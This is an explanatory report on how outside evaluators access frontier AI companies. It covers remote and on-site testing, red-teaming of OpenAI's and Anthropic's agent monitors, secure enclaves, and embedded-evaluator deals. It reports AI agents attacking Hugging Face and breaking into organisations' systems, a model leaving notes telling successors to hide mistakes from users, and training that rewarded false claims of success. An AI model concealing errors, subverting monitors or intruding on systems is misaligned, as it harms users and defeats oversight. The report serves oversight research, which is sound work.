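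The developer then has trouble learning from the results, because most of its engineers are not allowed to read the transcripts. NNSA dealt with this by giving Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level its technical staff could access. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. This worked for a single filter, but it would be too slow for the repeated rounds of attack and repair that UK AISI and OpenAI went through in 2025.

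CAISI's May 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, and Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified set of hacking tests. Neither is evidence that anyone has run such a test. But a classified test would leave little public record, so some may have been run without outsiders knowing.

### Attacks on the companies' own monitoring

METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 is hard to classify as remote or on-site. METR describes its researcher as "working from inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems", which could mean a desk in the office or an account on the company's network. The progress report doesn't give the number of days, if any, that the researcher spent on the premises. The exercise is good evidence that testing a company's monitoring requires internal access, but weaker evidence that it requires a visit.

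The researcher played a misbehaving AI agent and tried to defeat the software that Anthropic uses to watch its agents. The imitation was imperfect because the monitors did not have access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks that with this access, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that such an attack would be very hard for current models, whose written reasoning a company can monitor.

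The next exercise took place on OpenAI's premises, where METR and Redwood each had one researcher from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They were escorted on site and used devices issued by OpenAI that "never left the premises". They assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on the day they started, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

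The researchers found weaknesses at both companies. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. On-site evaluators cannot check fixes made after they leave unless the contract provides for a second visit or continuing access.

The terms for publishing the OpenAI results were stricter than those for some remote tests. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. The summary appeared ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own authority. After its remote test of GPT-5, by contrast, METR could describe what it had removed. METR and Redwood say they expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

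Neither exercise obviously required testers to be on site. To attack a monitoring system, a tester has to read its code, run agents under it and see which actions raise an alert. A tester can do all of this remotely with an account on the company's network, and a company that lets its own engineers work on the system from home already accepts that such work can be done remotely. But remote access doesn't prevent a tester from photographing the screen. OpenAI's rules on escorts and devices address that kind of leak, so confidentiality seems to explain the visit better than the testing method does.

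### Six days with the Hugging Face records

Two METR employees and one from Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's premises. They began while the monitoring exercise was still under way and finished a few days after it ended. The plan was to spend two days there, 30 and 31 July. Wijk and colleagues then sent OpenAI a report with questions about how it had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. They said in their second report that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them again for 15 and 16 August, a weekend, and gave them a much larger set of transcripts.

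The extra days greatly changed the evidence. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. A sample chosen that way will contain too many agents that attacked relative to those that only talked. On the third visit, they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set, from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board.

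To check how complete the records now were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. On the third visit they also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the message board, was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects.

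Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth. One helped examine 18.8 million more entries from the same storage area to confirm that they did not look like messages. OpenAI also looked up exact times for a sample of the agents' actions so the investigators could check their own estimates. It gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models, which they needed because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. OpenAI let them process 40 million tokens a minute at first, 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third.

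Even so, six days were too few. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors they did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no case of it lying but were not confident they would have detected one. Using another company's model might have reduced this risk, but it could have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. Toward the end of the last visit, the investigators had AI agents sort the messages by project but had no time to check exactly what the classifier had seen.

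OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, limiting it to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. The dates excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the questions did not cover the company's response to the incident. The investigators could not question the research model responsible for about 95 per cent of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and blocked all access, including for its own researchers.

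Even on the premises, the investigators worked with data that OpenAI assembled. They could ask for more, but could not search the company's records themselves. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise, but they had to take this partly on trust, as METR did with the answers to its written questions about GPT-5.

The investigators could have worked remotely, since nearly everything they analysed was text. Interviews may go better in person, but a video call is a reasonable substitute. Confidentiality was a stronger reason to work on OpenAI's premises. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, of which OpenAI allowed 30 into the public version, with others paraphrased. OpenAI also withheld details of how it had trained and used the research model. Keeping the same transcripts on a laptop in someone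 else's office would have risked a serious leak.

Visits probably got hard questions answered no faster than correspondence did. The investigators left on 31 July with questions about the data and returned on 5 August to clarify them. In November 2025, METR had also waited five days for OpenAI's written answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and in both cases somebody at OpenAI had to find the answer first.

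### Leaks and the evaluators' own security

Developers worry that a visiting evaluator will carry secrets to a rival. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published in October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed precautions with evaluators. Company employees would observe the visitors as they worked, and nobody could work inside two companies at the same time. Reuters' sources don't describe an actual leak.

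Both precautions have drawbacks. An observer protects the company's code, but an employee may be less candid with an evaluator when a colleague is listening. The ban on simultaneous work could become restrictive if several companies want visitors for months at a time, because few people have the skills for this work. It would have allowed METR to go to Anthropic in March and OpenAI in July, but METR had two overlapping engagements inside OpenAI for part of that summer. A large evaluator could manage a ban that applied to individuals, but one that applied to whole organisations would leave developers competing for the same few evaluators.

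It is also hard to protect secrets without hiding risks. One person who knows of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, details of how the research model in the Hugging Face case was trained might explain why the agents behaved as they did, but they would also interest a competitor.

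Remote testing avoids site visits but gives attackers something to steal from the evaluator. On 31 August 2026, METR disclosed two notable security incidents from that year. In the first, attackers stole an API key, the password-like code that lets a program use a model. In the second, attackers systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case.

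The stolen key gave access only to public models, so the thief gained little that a paying customer lacked. Losing a key to an unreleased model with its filters off would have been much worse. Six months earlier, METR had published an outline of how it protects confidential information, and it has used hacking its own infrastructure as a challenge task for AI agents. But a developer cannot easily judge how well a small nonprofit's precautions work. This matters less under OpenAI's rule that devices stay in the building, because the evaluator keeps no copy elsewhere.

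### Protecting secrets at a distance

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a task force to work out how outsiders could get deeper access without creating these risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports the results of three online workshops and consultations, which together involved 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. The project, which Google supported, covers private evaluators of closed models but not government regulators.

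The framework compares six kinds of access with seven kinds of security risk. The access ranges from sending queries to working with a model's internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. The risks are:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised credentials
- access that persists after it should have ended

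For each combination, the group gives an indicative severity rating. It then proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls, and says whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for them. The advantage is that a developer has to name the risk it is worried about. If the worry is a stolen password, for example, an account that expires after a week would remove most of that risk, so "security" would be a poor reason to refuse a tester token probabilities.

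Hurel and colleagues base the controls on ordinary security principles. Least privilege means giving each person only the access the task requires, and assuming a breach means planning for passwords to leak. Applying these principles to METR's stolen key would mean using existing technology to give each test a separate key with a low spending limit, an expiry date and an alarm for use from an unfamiliar place. The severity ratings are based on expert judgement, not on measurements of how often such incidents happen.

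A managed remote desktop would come closest to reproducing OpenAI's arrangement without requiring the evaluator to travel. The developer sets up a computer inside its own network and installs the code, records and tools that the evaluator needs. The evaluator logs in from elsewhere, typically with a physical security key as well as a password. The connection carries only keystrokes and mouse movements to the computer and a picture of the screen back to the evaluator. The developer blocks copying, printing and file transfers, records the session, and checks any notes or results before they leave. It closes the account when the work ends.

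This would have been enough for most of the Hugging Face analysis, including the use of AI models to read transcripts. It would not prevent someone from photographing the screen, and a developer could reasonably want to escort anyone viewing its most valuable code. It also gives the evaluator no privacy, because the developer can see every test question and tentative suspicion. That matters more in an investigation of the company's own conduct than in a virology test.

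Secure enclaves address the distrust on both sides. An enclave is a protected area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. A test would run roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test and on what results may come out.
2. The enclave loads the program and computes a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
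3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key built into the hardware. Both sides check the signature, so each knows that the agreed program is running on a genuine chip.
4. The developer sends the encrypted model and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions, and the enclave decrypts them inside the protected area.
5. The program runs the questions through the model, releases the agreed results and deletes the rest.

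Testing inside an enclave hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. The program could also record a fingerprint of the model. If the developer later provided the same proof for the released version, an evaluator could confirm that the model had not changed since the test, which is uncertain in many pre-release tests. A government institute with secret questions might be able to use an enclave instead of installing the model on its own machines, though officials would have to trust the chip with classified material.

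An enclave is much less suitable for the kind of work METR and Redwood did in 2026. Those researchers followed one discovery to the next, whereas an enclave runs a program that both sides approved in advance, so each new idea would need another approval. A frontier model also runs on many chips at once, so the protection has to cover the connections between them. Somebody still has to check that the permitted results do not gradually reveal the questions or the model.

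The published accounts of the exercises in the table mention neither remote desktops nor enclaves. Evaluators of frontier models have either used an ordinary API protected by a contract or worked on the developer's machines at its premises. A remote desktop would be easy to try, because companies already use them for staff and contractors. Enclaves need more development before anyone could rely on them for a model of this size.

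### What proximity adds

Whatever the test, evaluators in the same city as the developer can come in at short notice, and people who have met find it easier to ask each other awkward questions by telephone. METR and Redwood are both based in Berkeley, across the bay from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, so three visits in under three weeks, one at a weekend, were practical. For a team from London or Tokyo, the same visits would have meant three long flights or a fortnight in a hotel.

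The British government had such benefits in mind when it announced in May 2024 that UK AISI would open an office in San Francisco. It wanted to recruit local engineers and be close to the companies there. It is hard to tell how much the office contributed to the institute's good relations with OpenAI and Anthropic the following year, because the companies had their own reasons to want help with their safeguards. Being nearby also did not guarantee access to models. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute after the White House asked it to.

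Evaluators based near the developers can also hire people who know how the companies work, but the companies can hire the evaluators' staff just as easily, usually for more money. A staff member who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason to soften criticism of it now, even if the evaluator accepts no payment from OpenAI.

Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that while drafting and redacting their report they were conscious that a harsh one might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say these considerations affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly," that they give something up in return for their privileged access.

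That dependence would exist whether the evaluator worked remotely or on site. A visit also lets the company control which room and device the evaluator uses and which employees they meet. According to the magazine Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo Research may speak to during a planned four-month stay. A remote tester sees only what the model does, but chooses the prompts.

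## What do embedded evaluators add, and what access have they been given?

In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood researchers worked at OpenAI only for a single exercise or investigation. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised a broader arrangement, in which outside evaluators would work inside the company with much the same access as an employee. Both have since signed agreements with evaluators, but OpenAI's terms fall well short of what it promised.

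### What an embedded evaluator can examine

Someone testing a finished model can only guess how it came to behave as it does. Apollo Research lists the records that would help explain it: intermediate checkpoints, transcripts of the model's attempts during training, the tasks and rewards, the examples used for fine-tuning, and the developer's response to warning signs. Suppose a model in training falsely claims that its program works, without having run it, and the automatic grader gives it full marks. An evaluator who can see both the transcript and the reward knows that training encouraged the false claim. Someone testing only the finished model may notice only that it sometimes lies, or may miss this if it lies only when nobody checks.

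UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found notes in its training records that GPT-5.6 Sol had written to its successors during training. The notes told them to conceal mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. An outsider who received only the final checkpoint would have had little reason to look for such notes.

Embedded evaluators can also study incidents inside the company, which other testers hear about only if the company tells them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's proposal to read the transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. This could help show whether an incident was a one-off failure or part of a wider problem.

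An evaluator could measure how much of a company's activity its monitors cover by comparing the list of all agent runs with the list of runs a monitor processed. The evaluator could then follow a sample of alerts to see who received them and how those people responded. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, a gap that no test of the model could have revealed.

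An embedded evaluator can also check whether a company follows its own rules. For example, an evaluator who compared the settings of each training run with company policy might have caught Anthropic's accidental training on its models' chains of thought.

### The commitments of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first promise on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He wanted them to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. He said they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

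Amodei's larger aim was to get companies to improve their models more slowly, and he considered embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to do so. He compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's employees. But those supervisors work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas a company that takes in evaluators voluntarily can send them away. Amodei did call on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment.

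Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day. He called giving evaluators employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Neither promise settled which employee the evaluators' access should resemble. A new recruit in sales and the head of safety research see very different things. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, the body behind the AEF-1 standard, published an open letter that was more precise. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

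1. Evaluators should be independent and keep editorial control. No frontier AI company should own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and their pay should not depend on their findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies should be able to redact reports only through a time-limited process and only for specific reasons, such as security, privacy or intellectual property.
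4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same relevant systems, data, tools and "physical spaces" as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, as well as candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Companies may withhold the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

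More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several work for evaluators, among them the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff. Evaluators would benefit from the terms through better access and safer funding, but the terms also address weaknesses in earlier contracts, such as OpenAI's right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

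The letter cites supportive statements from the heads of other companies, including Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Nadella also warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. His worry is reasonable, since METR features in almost every arrangement. However, endorsing the idea commits a company to little until it has to agree on terms.

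### What Apollo and METR want to investigate

Apollo and METR have different ideas about how to use such access. Apollo builds its assessment around the claims a developer makes about safety, and looks for evidence that would confirm or refute them. At OpenAI it will examine four claims about "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the rules and safeguards that are supposed to control it:

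- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

This makes clear what would count as a failure. For example, finding a training task that rewarded a model for disabling a monitor would cast serious doubt on the first claim. The four claims also support one another. A clean record in internal use is much weaker evidence of safety if a model could plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning. But Apollo may miss a danger that none of the claims mentions, and the company has a say in which claims to test.

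METR's proposals, published by early October, begin with what the public needs to know about the risk of losing control of AI. METR wants to analyse a developer's internal incidents and find out whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. It also wants to know whether the company's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. A third proposal covers how much AI is speeding up the company's development of more capable models. No test of a finished model could measure that, because it depends on how much work staff give to AI and how much faster they get results.

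### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic announced the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, the same day as the Forum's letter. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators will be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to employees. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were still undecided and that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

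Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Together that would be about $400 million a year, several times UK AISI's budget. For now Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though in the long term it would prefer funding from governments or a pooled fund, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

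The main objection is that Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on the model. A damaging report from Faculty could make Claude harder to sell, and Accenture would lose business along with Anthropic. The partnership seems to be the sort of "other significant commercial business" that the Forum's first condition rules out. Anthropic defends the choice by arguing that Accenture knows how businesses use AI. That knowledge is useful for testing products, but much less useful for finding out whether Anthropic breaks its own rules during training.

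The agreement is not exclusive, which reduces the problem somewhat. In September Anthropic promised to name more evaluators within weeks and said that Accenture would work with other developers too, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic was also discussing a pilot with METR that METR would fund itself. The Straits Times reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's links with people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. METR's answer is that neither AI companies nor the executives who run them fund its work. A second evaluator without Accenture's commercial interest would still be valuable, particularly if the two were free to disagree in public.

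By early October, METR was investigating the incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposed making them part of American AI legislation. The weakness in his comparison of these evaluators with bank supervisors is that a company can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and a law could prevent that.

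### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro, the four organizations can receive checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, depending on the task, and can talk to the people responsible for the work. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz provides the most detailed comparison of the four in his newsletter, thezvi, which quotes OpenAI and Apollo at length.

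| Evaluator | Task | Team and length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly subvert their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; team size not stated | Nothing about models used only internally |
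| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Not stated | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo will be able to read training code, datasets, and records of the model's reasoning and rewards. It can also send its own prompts to intermediate checkpoints. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo must stay within agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold material just because it is unfavourable.

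OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee worried about a manager's decision is unlikely to raise it with Apollo under these rules.

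Under a further restriction, Apollo can publish what employees have told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo would ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's logs, if those logs were within the agreed scope. If they were not, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing an employee's mistake as fact, but it could also keep a true and serious finding from the public.

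Apollo's terms improve on those of the summer's monitoring exercise, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose redactions without approval. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

METR has more freedom to choose its questions. Within the one training run, it can set its own priorities, follow up on what it finds, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed. The two also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, without settling its scope. Neither assessment covers METR's third proposal, on how much AI is speeding up research.

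Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. The two then plan about eight weeks of work in early 2027, covering more models and how test results affect release decisions. Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, which is a serious limitation because the Hugging Face attack came mostly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Transluce's chief executive signed the Forum's letter two months before OpenAI announced these terms, so he presumably thought a limited assessment was better than none.

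Goodfire's researchers will use their own software to analyse a model's internal computations during training. They hope to find problems that ordinary monitoring misses, which would be especially useful if models stop writing down their reasoning in readable form. But the results go mainly to OpenAI's staff, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work.

Goodfire also has commercial ties to the industry. OpenAI had discussed buying it for more than $5 billion, over four times its February 2026 valuation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. The stake is small, but a company that hopes to sell to the developers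 it examines would struggle to meet the Forum's first condition.

### The promises compared with the terms

The table sets the September promises and the Forum's conditions beside what the two companies have announced. Anthropic's column describes its September announcement.

| | Promise or condition | Anthropic and Accenture | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | "Ongoing" (Amodei) | Investment planned over five years | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
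| Systems | Employee-like (Amodei, Altman) | "Comparable to an employee's" | Selected models and records; no Slack |
| Conversations | Candid and one-to-one (Forum) | Direct, in general terms | Approved employees only, for Apollo |
| Company conduct | Verify safety commitments (Amodei) | Included | Not a main task for any evaluator |
| Publication | Limited redactions (Forum) | Undecided | Redactions can cover supporting evidence |
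| Other business | None of significance (Forum) | Joint business group | Goodfire hopes to sell to several developers |

OpenAI's critics focus on the second and third rows. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. This is a major omission because messages record what staff thought before anyone knew an outsider would ask. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a run with suspicious activity did not need to be stopped. An evaluator who had read that discussion at the time might have questioned the decision weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

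Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made some of the strongest criticisms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that he had watched evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public pledge. According to thezvi, nobody had a good answer.

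The three former OpenAI employees are in a dispute with the company, so their claims call for some caution, but they worked closely with outside evaluators and the published terms support their main point. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's stated reason for firing them involved improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, the remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

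Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, and he thinks it picked good partners. His main complaint is that none of the four partners will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He is right about the first phase, although Transluce's planned work on release decisions would come close to such a check.

In its defence, OpenAI says that it has to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and that there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluations yet. It told Boise State Public Radio that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time, and that they can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators access to some of its most sensitive research tools and models.

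The security argument has some force, because a company's messages include customers' secrets and employees' private affairs. The Forum's letter also makes an exception for customers' data. But these concerns would justify closing only some Slack channels. The lack of standards is a weaker excuse, because no standards existed when Altman made his pledge either.

Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure, according to UA.News. That description is fair if the second phase is broader. Transluce's follow-on work is the most concrete sign so far of a broader second phase, and an agreement on METR's second assessment would be another.

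### Turning access into evidence

Even complete access would not guarantee reliable conclusions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence and discusses how to make the results of embedded evaluation useful. To turn the material they can access into evidence, evaluators need a clear claim, a sample that the company has not selected, and a method that would probably have found a problem if one existed.

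Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, shows how hard this can be. Suppose Apollo reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no attempts. By a standard statistical rule, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate is about three divided by the sample size, or one in 1,000. If OpenAI had ten million such transcripts, that limit would still be consistent with 10,000 attempts.

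Anthropic's break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 3,000 of those runs would have had only about a 12 per cent chance of including at least one. To find events this rare, an evaluator needs an automated monitor that searches every transcript, and must then measure how much the monitor misses. One way is to plant artificial examples of subversion among the transcripts and count how many the monitor catches. An evaluator who received only transcripts that OpenAI's own monitors had flagged could learn how often those monitors raise false alarms, but not what they miss.

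More access can also make results harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that broadening an evaluation from one model to a whole system, then to several agents, adds many sources of variation. An embedded evaluator has to deal with all of these and with the people who run the system.

The best argument for the narrow scope of OpenAI's pilots is that six people with four months and four defined claims may produce stronger evidence than the same people with full access but no specific question. It does not justify letting OpenAI choose the interviewees or the models, because that makes the sample less reliable.

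### Permissions and a desk in the building

Most of the benefits that Anthropic and the Forum describe depend on what an evaluator has permission to see. Checkpoints, rewards, training settings, monitoring logs and incident records are files on the company's servers. An evaluator with a senior employee's account could study them remotely, but without an account could not study them even from the company's office. Checking whether the company follows its own rules also depends on access, because it mostly means comparing written policies with records of what staff and software did.

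To follow the company's decisions, an evaluator needs access to messages, documents and meetings. Much of a decision may happen in conversation, so an evaluator in the building could hear about it earlier and notice disagreements that aren't recorded in the minutes. But an evaluator who had full access to Slack and was invited to meetings by video would probably learn more than one who sat among the researchers for four months without either.

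A desk at the developer's office is most useful for informal conversations. An employee who would never put a concern in writing might mention it over lunch, and an evaluator who is there every day has time to earn people's trust. Von Arx says interviews help outsiders find their blind spots, and an unplanned conversation may do this better because the evaluator doesn't need to know what to ask. But these conversations also depend on permission. Under Apollo's terms, an unapproved employee who began one would have to wait while Apollo informed OpenAI.

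The Forum's condition on physical spaces would also give evaluators permission to enter the rooms that senior risk staff use, without requiring them to work there. This would matter if a company kept its most sensitive code on machines in a locked room, or if an evaluator wanted to check who could reach the servers that hold the weights.
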